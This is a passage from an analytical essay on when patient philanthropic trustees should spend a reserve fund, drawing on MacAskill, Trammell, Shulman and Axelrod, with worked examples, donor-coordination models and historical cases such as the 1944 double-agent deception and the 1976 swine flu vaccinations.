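Two of the three values of β in the table are above 1, and for these the trigger model implies that the trustees should never spend. If β stays above 1, spending in decade *n* does β^*n* times as much good as spending today, so for any planned spending date, a later one would do more good. Trustees who always choose the later date never spend, and so do no good. If β is exactly 1, spending later does as much good as spending today, so they never have a reason to stop waiting.

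This is the *philanthropist's paradox*. Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* traces the same problem in economics to Tjalling Koopmans, who called it the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Economists have used it to argue for discounting the future, since people who gave future benefits full weight would apparently save for ever.

The trustees could bind themselves to spend by a certain date. When it came, they would have to spend even though they could see that waiting another decade would do more good. That is still better than never spending. But whatever date they choose, a later one would be better, so the argument for binding themselves gives them no basis for choosing a date.

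Another reason not to wait forever is that the future will end. MacAskill notes that each generation of delay leaves less of the future to influence, which must eventually outweigh the benefit of waiting. This takes a very long time. Suppose the good done by spending is proportional to the time civilisation has left. With net growth of 5% a year, the trustees should wait until about 20 years before the end. With net growth of 0.3%, about what remains of a one-point lead over the world economy after the losses above, they should wait until about 320 years before it (own arithmetic).

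Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, models an agent with a stock of resources and spending opportunities that arrive at random, vary in quality and stop at a known deadline. The agent becomes less selective as the deadline approaches. Trustees without a known deadline cannot use this rule. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, argues that giving equal weight to the future could never actually trap people in endless saving. He argues that the real difficulty is that people cannot work out how much to save because they cannot foresee the end of the world. He considers discounting a defensible response, as long as people combine it with a rule against risking catastrophe.

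Growth also has a limit. If world output is $100 trillion a year, a $10 million fund that grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy will match a year's output after about 1,600 years, and it can't keep outgrowing the economy for long after that. But if the fund has a 0.7% chance of being lost each year, it has only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of lasting until then (own arithmetic). The case for waiting so long therefore depends on a tiny chance of being enormously rich. MacAskill accepts that reasoning in a footnote, saying that even a very low probability of holding a large part of the world's wealth could have great expected value. Trustees who distrust such bets can stop waiting much earlier.

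With diminishing returns, waiting stops being worthwhile sooner. If the curvature of recipients' wellbeing is above 1, there is a maximum amount of good that money can do for one person, and that maximum falls as people grow richer without donations. Reworking the model in *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* with a curvature above 1 gave a best date for donating, which depended partly on the number of possible recipients.

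In practice, the trigger stays finite as long as β falls below 1 at some point, though a period of good returns before then raises it. With the bell-curve evidence used earlier, the best trigger was a Bayes factor of about 4 when β was 0.9. If β will be 1.2 for the next ten decades and 0.9 afterwards, the trustees should now demand a factor of at least 25 (own arithmetic). That is high, but below MacAskill's limit of 100 for the evidence about our own century.

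### How slowly should a single donor spend?

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Much of the paper concerns how donors affect one another, but even a single donor has a reason to spend slowly.

Trammell's basic model, as MacAskill describes it, makes the good done at any time depend on how much the donor spends, how quickly returns diminish and how influential the time is. Suppose influentialness is constant and investments earn *r* a year. Let δ be the yearly rate at which future spending loses expected value because the fund may fail or civilisation may end. The best plan makes the last dollar spent in each year do as much expected good as it would have done if the donor had saved it for another year. With curvature η, yearly spending should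 therefore grow at a rate of (*r* − δ)/η. A fund that spends a constant share *s* grows at *r* − *s*, and setting the two rates equal gives

*s* = *r* − (*r* − δ)/η

Solutions of this kind date back to the economist Frank Ramsey's work in 1928. The table shows the share a donor should spend each year if investments earn 5% (own calculations).

| Curvature of returns to spending (η) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.7% | δ = 3% |
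|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no best rate | no best rate | 1.0% |
| 1 | no best rate | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

"No best rate" marks the philanthropist's paradox, in which a smaller share always does more good than the one the donor chooses. This can happen even with diminishing returns, since a donor with logarithmic returns and no discounting still saves forever. Everywhere else in the table, the donor should spend at most 4% a year. With δ at 0.7% and logarithmic returns, the trustees of the $10 million fund should spend about $70,000 in the first year. They would spend more when evidence of a crucial window appeared, because influentialness would no longer be constant.

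Trammell thinks donors should generally be more patient than other people because interest partly compensates savers for their impatience. Savers demand a return both because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, and because they prefer to have things sooner. A donor who gives equal weight to people in 2026 and 2126 needs compensation only for the first reason, but earns the full return. Replying to Bouchard in December 2025, Trammell wrote that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the people themselves would like. One weakness of this argument is that some of the 5.2% return on shares compensates investors for the risk of a bad century, which a patient donor also bears.

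Bouchard objects that poor people could do the investing themselves. If a donor gives them $10 billion today and they put it in an index fund at 7%, they and their heirs will have $8.68 trillion in 2126, the same amount the donor would have had by investing it for them. If they spend it on food or medicine instead, that is probably because spending does them more good. Bouchard asks whether poor people would want a foundation to take half their wealth and invest it for them for twenty years.

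A commenter answered that this works only for people alive now. If the people who most need help will live three generations from now, money given today will reach them only after two generations have spent part of it. Bouchard replied that a donor could give larger sums to fewer people, such as $1 million each to 10,000 people, who could then afford to invest most of it. The recipients would still be free to spend the money rather than keep it for their great-grandchildren. Arithmetic cannot settle the disagreement, which is about whether the donor should respect the recipients' choices or give equal weight to descendants whose interests the recipients may undervalue.

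The objection is much weaker against a reserve for crucial windows. Families who receive cash today will not pool it in 2090 to contain a new disease, however well they invest it. For emergencies, Bouchard argues instead that a dedicated long-term fund is unnecessary because donors can keep their own money invested and active foundations can redirect their budgets. That may be right for a threat everyone can see, but it is less convincing for a 1% signal, since Lewis's argument depends on someone acting before the threat is obvious.

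Bouchard also sees a nearly 100% chance that even countries like England would ban such funds if they tried to become as rich as simple extrapolation implies, and he thinks a ban would be right because such wealth threatens democracy. If he is right, the enormous gains from waiting many centuries mostly disappear, but a fund that lasts a few decades and stays small loses little. Trammell replied that his argument already allows for a yearly risk of confiscation, and that giving now could still be better than waiting exactly 100 years. His argument implies only that giving at some later date is probably better than giving now, until patient money makes up a large share of the funding for the same people.

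When to spend a reserve depends on more than its return. Shortly after the COVID-19 pandemic began, Trammell said it was probably not a moment for patient donors to spend more. He expected most of the damage to fall within a few years, and governments and less patient donors were already willing to pay. He thought patient donors should wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to prepare better for the next pandemic.

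### Whether later generations will know more

Even if the money didn't grow, later trustees might use it better. MacAskill's "inductive argument" is that people's ability to do good has risen over the centuries, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both will probably keep growing, so people in the future should be able to do more good with the same resources.

MacAskill finds the trend in recent decades as well as over the centuries since 1600. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s and reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and 1990s. Population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984, and MacAskill doubts that without it anyone would reliably have put reducing existential risk ahead of other causes. In ordinary philanthropy, donors in the 1920s could not buy cheap life-saving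 medicines for the world's poorest people because the technology did not exist. Donors in the 1970s could help eradicate smallpox at very low cost, but MacAskill doubts they could have known in advance how well it would work.

Many of the most important questions are still open. MacAskill's examples are how synthetic biology and artificial intelligence will develop, how well civilisation could recover from a disaster, and how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. He also argues that people with long-term aims may have less influence when the economy and technology are changing quickly, because their plans go out of date. This is another reason to wait for a calmer period, although rapid change may also bring the dangers that make a moment crucial.

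The smallpox example can support either waiting or acting early. Later donors understand public health better, but they can't pay to eradicate smallpox, because others have already done it. Carl Shulman thinks 1960 was a better time than the present to work on long-run risks, for a similar reason. Waiting to learn more increases a donor's influence only if good opportunities don't run out faster than knowledge grows.

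Moral progress can lead trustees to count the same change in values inconsistently, as a loss when they estimate how long a fund will stay true to its purpose and as a gain when they estimate how wisely their successors will spend it. Wiblin and colleagues mention the Rhodes Scholarships, whose original charter limited them to "white Christian men". Keeping that rule would have preserved the founder's values but done harm. Trustees who expect moral progress should give their successors freedom to change the aims, and then count only changes for the worse in *l*.

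In MacAskill's value-of-information example, the donor has a 60% chance of choosing well and a later person has an 80% chance, so passing the money on is worthwhile as long as at least 75% of its value arrives. If the later person lives ten years from now, the fund can shrink by up to 2.8% a year, but if they live a hundred years from now, it can shrink by only 0.29% a year (own arithmetic). Slowly improving knowledge is therefore a good reason to hold a fund only if the fund keeps its value.

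Most of MacAskill's evidence concerns how to do good rather than how to recognise when a crucial window is open. Doctors learned which medicines work by treating many patients and seeing who recovered. Trustees get little such feedback about crucial windows, so Lewis could still be right to doubt that anyone will learn to recognise them, despite centuries of medical and scientific progress. Some progress does help with timing. For instance, people learned more from the theory of nuclear winter about how much damage a nuclear war could do, and so about how much was at stake in preventing one.

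If detection never improves, the trustees face the same range of signals every decade. Waiting then gives them only the fund's growth and one more draw from that range. Whether that is worth waiting for depends entirely on β and on how good the best draws are. If detection improves, the reserve becomes more valuable.

In the bell-curve example, suppose the average score in windows rises from 2 to 3, so that the trustees catch 90% of windows instead of 62% with the same rate of false alarms. With β at 0.9, the reserve's value rises from about 4.0 to 6.3 times what the trustees could achieve by spending blindly. So if the better detection will arrive next decade, their trigger today should rise from a Bayes factor of about 4 to about 6. Ignoring all signals until the improvement arrives is worthwhile only if it will arrive within about 44 years. With β at 0.98, the value rises from 12.3 to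 about 26, and the limit is about 370 years (own arithmetic).

Better detection is thus a strong reason to wait a long time only when the fund loses little by waiting. MacAskill expects the growth of understanding to slow eventually, and thinks it may already have been slowing for fifty years. Once it levels off, he says, people might well spend large parts of their resources at particularly pivotal moments. Lewis thinks they should already do this, because he doubts they will ever see much better evidence.

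### Training people as a form of saving

MacAskill's definition of investment covers more than money. Someone who spends time increasing the number of people who want to do the most good is investing, because those people can act later. An organisation that trains researchers or founds a field is also investing, even though it records the money as spent. An agent who spends the whole budget on such work every year may be saving more than one who keeps it in shares.

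Toby Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk distinguishes work that is better done early from work that is better done late. Work aimed at a specific danger is often better done late, because people far from the event can't see clearly what they will face. But changing a field's direction is easier while the field is young, and people who improve their skills or recruit others early benefit for many years. Some research also requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, so hiring more people at the last moment can't shorten it much. Trustees waiting for a crucial moment can therefore begin with recruitment, training and basic research, and leave most specialised work until the danger is clearer.

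Trained staff, however, are a less durable reserve than money. If a tenth leave each year, about 12 of every 20 people will remain after five years, but only two or three after twenty years. Trustees who expect the crucial moment in twenty years should train most of the staff shortly before it, unless each person brings in about one successor every ten years, which would keep the group at its original size (own arithmetic).

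## What changes when other people also save or spend?

The spending rates so far are based on the assumption that only the trustees fund the causes they care about. In practice, other donors support the same causes. Many are less patient than the trustees, and some may be saving for the same crucial window.

### Donors with different patience

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies two donors who pay for the same *public good*, meaning both value what the money achieves, whoever spends it. Each has a fixed budget that earns interest until spent, and chooses how much to spend at each date. The good done depends on their total spending, with diminishing returns. The donors differ only in their discount rates, which measure how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed. Real donors differ in this way. In a survey of effective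 altruists that Trammell cites, 44% of the 377 people who answered gave later benefits full weight, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more.

In a simplified version with two decades (own example), the trustees and an impatient donor have $10 million each, returns to spending are logarithmic, and money earns no interest. The trustees value the two decades equally, but the donor gives the second decade half the weight of the first. Acting alone, the trustees would spend $5 million in each decade, and the donor would spend $6.7 million in the first and $3.3 million in the second. If both kept to those plans, they would spend a total of $11.7 million in the first decade and $8.3 million in the second.

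The trustees' money would then do more good in the second decade, so they would move some of it there. This would give the impatient donor a reason to move money into the first decade. Both would keep moving money until the impatient donor spends all $10 million in the first decade and the trustees spend all of theirs in the second. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium* because neither can do better by changing plans alone. Total spending is split evenly between the decades, as the trustees wanted, even though they spend nothing in the first.

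If the two donors were equally patient, any plans that added up to $10 million in each decade would be an equilibrium. If their patience differed even slightly, the only equilibrium would be for each donor to pay for a separate decade. Trammell finds the same pattern over an unlimited future. If the donors fix their plans at the same time, the impatient one pays for everything up to some date, and the patient one pays for everything afterwards.

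Usually, though, donors can watch each other and adjust, which helps the impatient one. Suppose the example has a third decade, to which the impatient donor gives a quarter weight. That donor has $16 million and the trustees have $12 million. If both fix their plans at the start, total spending is $14 million in the first decade and $7 million in each of the others, with the impatient donor paying $2 million of the second decade's total. If the impatient donor instead spends all $16 million in the first decade, the trustees have to cover the other two alone, and their best option is to spend $6 million in each. The impatient donor prefers this result to the fixed plans, and the trustees like it less (own arithmetic). The trustees could deter the early spending only by refusing to make up the shortfall, and they care too much about the later decades to do that.

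For logarithmic returns, Trammell's formula for the date when the patient donor takes over becomes

*t* = ln(1 + *k* × *B*₁δ₁/(*B*₂δ₂)) / δ₁

where *B*₁ and δ₁ are the impatient donor's budget and discount rate, and *B*₂ and δ₂ are the patient donor's. The factor *k* is 1 if they fix their plans at the same time and e^(δ₂/δ₁ − 1) if the impatient donor moves first. The table uses discount rates of 5% and 1% (own calculations).

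| Patient donor's share of the money | Years until the patient donor spends, plans fixed together | Years, impatient donor moves first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 24 |
| 10% | 77 | 61 |
| 1% | 124 | 108 |

With equal budgets, an impatient donor who moves first spends 7.2% of the fund in the first year, compared with 5% if it were the only donor. When the impatient donor's money runs out after 24 years, total spending drops by more than half, because the patient donor has to make a similar sum last forever (own arithmetic).

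When donors can respond to each other, this is only one of many equilibria. Trammell chooses it because it is the only one that resembles the outcome of a game with a distant but definite end. He also proves that the donors can sustain any arrangement that both prefer to it. In the three-decade example, both would prefer spending totals of $15 million, $7 million and $6 million to totals of $16 million, $6 million and $6 million. The impatient donor would have to save $1 million for the second decade, and the trustees would have to add $6 million to it. Once the second decade came, the trustees would prefer to add only $5.5 million and keep the rest for the third, and nothing would stop them (own arithmetic). Over an unlimited future, the impatient donor could respond to a broken promise by spending fast again, and that threat can persuade the trustees to keep their promise.

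A small patient donor gains the most from being free to wait. United States law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. If the trustees' $10 million is 1% of the money in their field and the other, impatient donor discounts at 5%, such a rule makes the trustees spend exactly as that donor would. By their own standards, the trustees would be better off with $10,000 and no rule. They could leave the $10,000 untouched for about 246 years, until it had grown to $2.2 billion and the other donor's money was gone (own calculations). Trammell proves more generally that a minimum spending rate costs a patient donor nearly the whole fund as the donor's share of the money approaches zero. An upper limit on spending never costs an impatient donor that much.

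The proof assumes that interest is steady, that funds never fail, and that the impatient donor expects the patient money to arrive. Trammell has suggested a 0.5% yearly risk from confiscation and changed values, which gives a fund only a 29% chance of lasting 246 years (own arithmetic). An impatient donor who doubts that the patient money will arrive, or who cares only about the good done by their own gifts, will keep some money for later years. The trustees then lose less from that donor's impatience.

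Trammell's model has no crucial windows, but it bears on how the trustees should respond to a signal. Impatient donors will often have spent most of their money before a late window opens, so a reserve is worth more then. If an early signal attracts plenty of other money, the trustees can keep saving even when the signal's posterior is above the trigger they would use if they were the only donors.

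### Reserves held for the same window

Ten funds of $10 million each may all be waiting for the same window. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does a tenth as much good if all ten have already paid out as it does if only one has (own arithmetic). A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* noted that a future century could be more influential on average and still be a poor time for an extra donation, if concern for the long run had become popular and others had already funded the best projects. Trustees should therefore allow for what others will spend in a window when they estimate *V*, the good done by a unit spent there.

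The opposite danger is that everyone waits. Suppose one fund has enough money to deal with the window, any further money is wasted, and spending a fund now does four times as much good as saving it. If the funds cannot communicate and all follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to spend with a certain probability. Even at the best probability, the chance that nobody spends is about 6% with two funds and 21% with ten (own arithmetic). This problem can arise even when all the funds want the same outcome, because each has to allow for the chance that another will spend.

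In experiments, Milinski and colleagues studied a harder version, in which people also want to keep their own money. Each member of a group received money and could pay part of it into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached a target, everyone kept what they had left, but if it fell short, they all lost everything with a known probability. Many groups missed the target even when that probability was 90%, and people tended to delay paying until the second half of the game. They may have hoped that others would pay, or feared wasting money on a target the group would miss.

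In *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) study timing with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the simplest version, two players start with equal sums and the target equals one player's sum, so a fair share is half of what each has. If the players' risk of losing everything if they miss the target is below 50%, contributing a fair share costs more than it is worth, and contributions die out. Above 50%, a population can settle into contributing or not contributing, depending on how it starts. At a risk of 80%, 63% of starting populations learn to reach the target when there is one round of contributions. With two rounds, when players can respond to each other, more than 95% do.

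The extra round also changes when people pay. At risks between 50% and about 67%, most players pay early, because doing so leads some partners to match the payment. As the risk rises further, more players wait, and when the loss is certain, second-round payments are twice as common as first-round ones. Larger groups are less likely to reach the target. At a risk of 80%, pairs almost always reach it and groups of twelve usually fail, although more rounds reduce the gap.

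Self-interested players would do very little about a weak signal, because in this game nobody has a reason to pay more than the risk multiplied by their whole sum. A 1% risk therefore justifies giving up at most 1% of that sum. Donors who share a goal should often pay much more, since they also count what everyone else stands to lose. They also have less reason to free-ride, because they don't mind which of them pays if both would otherwise use the money equally well. But if the other donor has different aims or would spend the money badly later, each has a motive to wait for the other to pay.

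Acting in stages is a promising remedy for donors who mainly need to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested splitting a large joint payment into small consecutive ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith without risking much money. Reserve holders could pay for preparation first, then release larger sums as others match them. They could also agree in advance who goes first. Weesie found, in work cited by Hilbe and colleagues, that when one person's contribution is enough and some would lose less than others by making it, the person who would lose least volunteers without delay if players can choose when to act. Among reserve holders, that would be the fund whose money would do the least good later.

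### Reserves as insurance

Other people's money may also not be there when a cause needs it, which Carl Shulman gives as an important reason for saving. He suggests that a medium-sized donor can insure a cause against the risk that a very large funder, such as the Open Philanthropy Project, will never enter the area or will turn to something else.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that other donors will bring $90 million to a window and a 10% chance that they will bring nothing. The trustees bring $10 million either way. With logarithmic returns, the trustees' last dollar does ten times as much good if the other donors bring nothing, so just over half of its expected value comes from that 10% chance. If returns diminish twice as steeply (a curvature of 2), the share is about 92% (own arithmetic). MacAskill makes a similar point about the distant future. He writes that in 150 years effective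 altruism and its main funders may be gone, and anyone who had saved and passed the money to people with similar aims would then have an outsized effect.

The insurance works only if the trustees' fund survives what destroys the others. Shulman thinks a large foundation going astray meets this condition much better than a nuclear war, which would probably destroy the savings too. He suggests leaving messages in time capsules for survivors of a disaster like nuclear war, and using contracts that release money if funding collapses. Funds that use the same bank and advisers and hold the same shares give each other little protection.

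Shulman also doubts that remote possibilities can dominate the decision the way they do in some of MacAskill's examples. There may be a limit to how much good a donor can do, even one who is very rich or almost alone in giving. If so, as the chance of being the only remaining funder shrinks, the benefit of being in that position cannot keep growing enough to make up for it.

### Some people acting and some saving

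MacAskill's own preference is what he calls a mixed strategy, with some people working for impact now, in case this is a hinge of history, and others aiming at a hinge in the distant future. (In game theory the term means choosing at random, which is not what he has in mind.)

If every dollar does equal good, the all-or-nothing rule for a single fund applies here too, and a mixture cannot be the best plan. Being unsure which option is better does not change this, because the expected values already include that uncertainty. A small donor therefore has no reason to give half to each "to be safe" unless they dislike risk for its own sake.

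A group does better with a mixture of savers and spenders when returns diminish. A mixture also suits people with different skills, since a good disease modeller and a good fund manager would both waste time by swapping jobs. Later donors can also learn what to do from some present work, which makes their savings more useful.

None of these reasons favours an even or permanent split. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, 100 decades left and a prior of 1 in 1,000, the share to spend now is 1% when the posterior equals the prior, 9% at a posterior of 1%, and 83% at a posterior of 50% (own arithmetic). MacAskill's mixture is compatible with Lewis's strategy if the shares change with the evidence, but a community that always spends half and saves half is ignoring its signals.

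The right mix of saving and spending also applies to the community as a whole, so a small donor should look at what others are doing and put everything into whichever use has too little. Shulman pointed out in 2019 that most of effective altruism's resources, including its members' future careers, were already invested in some way, and that the community was perhaps spending only 1% or 2% of the total each year, or less. On those figures, a donor who wants the community to spend faster can reasonably give everything away now. MacAskill agreed that the community was mostly saving, but thought this was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as too few managers, and not because of a plan to spread spending over time.

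### One rule for everyone who sees the signal

A trigger for spending is a policy, because other people who see similar evidence may follow the same rule. The effects differ depending on whether those people live at the same time or centuries apart.

If one fund passes down the generations and the trustees spend all of it on the first signal with a 1% chance of being real, there is a 99% chance that they waste it on a false alarm. Their successors, who may see a much better signal, then have nothing to spend. If each era instead raises its own fund, one era's mistake doesn't affect the others' money. If a hundred eras each act on a 1% signal, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the signals is real (own arithmetic). But they use a hundred funds rather than one, so the comparison is fair only for resources that an era could not have passed on. Working lives are the clearest example.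 A researcher in 1950 cannot save her career for 2050, so she should work on the best signal she expects to see before she retires, even if it is weaker than the signal that should trigger spending from a permanent fund. A founder can give money some protection from earlier trustees' mistakes by locking parts of it away until fixed dates, but a locked part can't be used if the crucial moment comes sooner.

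Ten funds that exist at the same time give no such protection if they share the same evidence and the same trigger, because one false alarm empties them all. In the example above, a 1% signal justified spending about 9% of the community's money. Ten all-or-nothing funds could come close to that if one spent everything and the other nine spent nothing. They can arrange this by setting different triggers. If each board instead calculates the best rule for a lone fund, all ten will choose the same rule and spend at the same time.

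For a single inherited fund, thinking about policies leads to the same advice as thinking about the present decision. The best rule for the founder to write down in advance is also the best one for each later board to follow, because the value of waiting already accounts for future alarms. The two ways of thinking lead to different advice in one part of the debate.

### When a signal suggests a simulation

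*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* includes an argument about computer simulations that MacAskill left out of his later chapter, according to a note he added to the post. People in the distant future might run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and they would probably simulate crucial periods more often than dull ones, just as historians study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. Someone who seems to live at the hinge of history is then more likely to be in a simulation. Preventing extinction would matter much less in a simulation, because the simulated world probably has a short future and its makers could start another when it ended. Evidence that we live at a hinge should therefore do little to raise the probability that matters for action, which is the probability that we live at a hinge and are not in a simulation. MacAskill was reluctant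 to put much weight on this argument.

Shulman replied with an example that uses invented numbers. In his example, people at the real hinge can affect 10^60 future people, and later simulators copy them 10^50 times. People in an ordinary period can affect 10^55 future people and are copied 10^42 times. The copies affect nobody outside their own lives. Among all the people who seem to be at a hinge, the real ones still have nearly all the influence, so the value of how such people act comes almost entirely from the real ones. He said this would change if most of the value in history lay inside simulations.

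The same numbers give the opposite result for a person who considers only their own act. Someone who seems to be at the hinge has about a 1 in 10^50 chance of being the original, so they expect to affect about 10^10 people. Someone in the ordinary period expects to affect 10^13. The hinge therefore looks a thousand times less influential than the ordinary period, although the real people at the hinge have 100,000 times as much influence as the real people in the ordinary period (own arithmetic).

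MacAskill answered that simulations could still change what one should do. The most momentous period might produce a thousand times as many simulations as the twentieth most momentous without being a thousand times as influential. The possibility of being in the less momentous period would then deserve more weight than it would without simulations.

Another commenter traced this conclusion to two assumptions. One is the self-sampling assumption behind MacAskill's prior, with the agent's simulated copies now included in the random draw. The other is *causal decision theory*, which counts only the effects that the agent's own act causes. In the commenter's example, two worlds are equally likely and each contains one real version of the agent, but the more momentous world also contains 1,000 simulated versions who cannot tell that they are not real. Under self-sampling, the agent has a 1 in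 2,002 chance of being the real person in the momentous world and a 1 in 2 chance of being the real person in the less momentous world.

Suppose one project does 10 units of good if the real person carries it out in the momentous world, another does 1 unit in the lesser world, and neither does any good elsewhere. Under causal decision theory, the first project is worth about 0.005 units and the second 0.5, so the agent should choose the second. But anyone writing a rule in advance for every version of the agent would value the first at 5 units, half of 10, and the second at 0.5 (own arithmetic). The agent would have wanted to commit to the first project beforehand but now chooses the second. The commenter suspected that a bookmaker could exploit such an agent with a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

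Changing either assumption removes the conflict, and each of the three alternatives here leads to the first project. The *self-indication assumption* gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers like the agent, so the agent is equally likely to be the real person in either world. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent considers what its choice indicates as well as what it causes. Since every copy reasons alike, choosing the first project is evidence that the real person in the momentous world has chosen it too. Under *updateless decision theory*, the agent follows the policy that would have been best before any evidence came in.

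Simulations can still matter when one thinks about policies. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, a paper by Brian Tomasik, concludes that they somewhat raise the importance of helping people in the short term compared with shaping the far future. The paper also treats the choice as a policy for all of one's indistinguishable copies, so the answer depends on how many there are and what fraction of them are in simulations. Even a copy that cannot affect the long run can relieve suffering in its own world, and this small benefit occurs once for every copy. With Shulman's numbers, if each copy helps one person, the total is 10^50, a ten-billionth of what the real people at the hinge can affect (own arithmetic). With many more simulations or a smaller real future, short-term help could matter more. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, so trustees who accept the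 policy view have little reason to raise their trigger merely because a strong signal might also indicate a simulation.

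## How have real rules for releasing reserves performed?

No fund is known to have been saved for centuries and then spent at a crucial moment. But armies, health officials and aid agencies have all held reserves for emergencies, and there are records of what led them to release those reserves and what happened next.

### Britain's double agents

During the Second World War, British intelligence caught German spies in Britain and turned many of them into double agents, who sent their German controllers reports that the British had written or approved. The reserve was the Germans' trust in these agents, which the British built up by including a good deal of true information in the reports. One large lie could destroy that trust, because the Germans might later work out who had deceived them, so the British saved that lie for the invasion of France. In 1944 the agents helped persuade German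 commanders that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks.

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats the double agents as one case of a general problem that also arises with cracked codes and new weapons. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to judge whether the current occasion is important enough. Axelrod drew on a 1972 history by J. C. Masterman, who had chaired the committee that supervised the agents.

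Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game in which the player pays to keep rolling and collects a prize on stopping. Always stopping after the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher is the best strategy and earns $8.25 on average, while waiting for a six loses $3. These figures fit a game that costs $3.50 a roll and pays $3 for each spot on the final roll (own reconstruction).

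Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, restate the model with two probabilities. *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner does not use it now. *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work if the owner does use it. The owner knows the present stakes, *s*, but knows only how likely various stakes are in future years, and uses the resource whenever *s* reaches a threshold *T*. Let *G*(*T*) be the average stakes on those occasions, *w* the value today of a unit of benefit next year, and *R* the value of the resource. Then

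*R* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (*G*(*T*) + *wSR*) + (1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)) × *wPR*

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the resource, gains *G*(*T*) on average and may still have it afterwards. The second part covers years in which the owner waits. Solving for *R* gives

*R* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / (1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*))

and the best threshold is the one that makes *R* largest. Suppose a die sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4. A threshold of 3 lets the owner act in two years out of three, with average stakes of 4.5, so *R* is 3/0.52, or 5.77. Acting every year gives 5.47, and waiting for a five or a six gives 4.58. The table shows the best threshold for other values that Axelrod and Iliev work out.

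| Chance of surviving a year unused (*P*) | Chance of surviving use (*S*) | Lowest roll worth acting on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | half of *P* | 1 |
| 50% to 70% | half of *P* | 2 |
| 80% to 90% | half of *P* | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 50% to 60% | 2 |
| 80% | 70% to 80% | 1 |

Both probabilities make the resource more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. An owner whose resource keeps well can wait for high stakes, while an owner who can probably use it again has little reason to wait. Writing the condition for acting as *s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*R* (own derivation) makes the reason clearer, because the right-hand side is what the owner expects to lose by acting. Money can't be spent twice, so *S* is zero and *wP* serves as the retention factor β. The condition is then the same comparison with the value of waiting that the trustees make.

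Rare, very high stakes also raise the threshold. If the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, and the resource has a 90% chance of surviving if unused and 45% if used, the owner should act only on the top two faces instead of the top four (own arithmetic). But long quiet periods can lower the threshold. Axelrod notes that if the risk to the resource is constant per year, a resource in peacetime faces a good deal of risk between important events. Its owner may do better to use it on something modest. The same applies to trustees who expect centuries between signals.

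The British seem to have made neither error in 1944. They used the resource when the stakes were about as high as they would ever be, and it even survived, since the Germans went on trusting one of the main agents and awarded him the Iron Cross. Protecting a different secret, their reading of German codes, may have done harm earlier in the war. Axelrod cites one historian who says the British let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to keep that secret, and two who deny it.

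The British also had a much easier problem than the trustees because the Allies chose the date of the invasion themselves, so they could not mistake an ordinary month for the crucial one. Axelrod's model likewise assumes that the owner knows the present stakes. It is a good guide to how long to hold a reserve when the right moment to use it will be obvious, but Lewis's agent has to act on a signal that is probably false.

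### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

American health officials acted on a weak signal in 1976. That January and February, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one collapsed and died after leaving his sickbed for a forced march. Harvey Fineberg, a public health specialist who later investigated the episode, told WNYC Studios that the virus was swine flu, of the type that had caused the 1918–19 pandemic. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), nobody had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s.

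In March, David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of a pandemic and gave the government two weeks to decide. President Gerald Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. The reserve was public money, the country's capacity to make and deliver vaccine, and the public's trust in health officials. The signal was one outbreak at one base. No further condition had to be met before vaccination began, so the possibility of a pandemic was in effect the trigger.

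Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, record that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine and that the disease never reappeared. Officials suspended the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. The added risk was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases (own arithmetic). Public health authorities also lost credibility, which they would need in any later emergency. Within two weeks of taking office, the new Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release other flu vaccine that his department had withheld because of the syndrome.

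This was a false alarm, but acting on it could still have been right if a missed pandemic would have been bad enough. Neustadt and Fineberg therefore criticise how officials decided more than the fact that they acted. In the chapter *Reflections*, they say that a pandemic was always less likely than not, and that Sencer heard this from almost everyone he consulted. Yet he and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to estimate the probability. As long as they told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, nothing he learned over the summer could give him a reason to change course.

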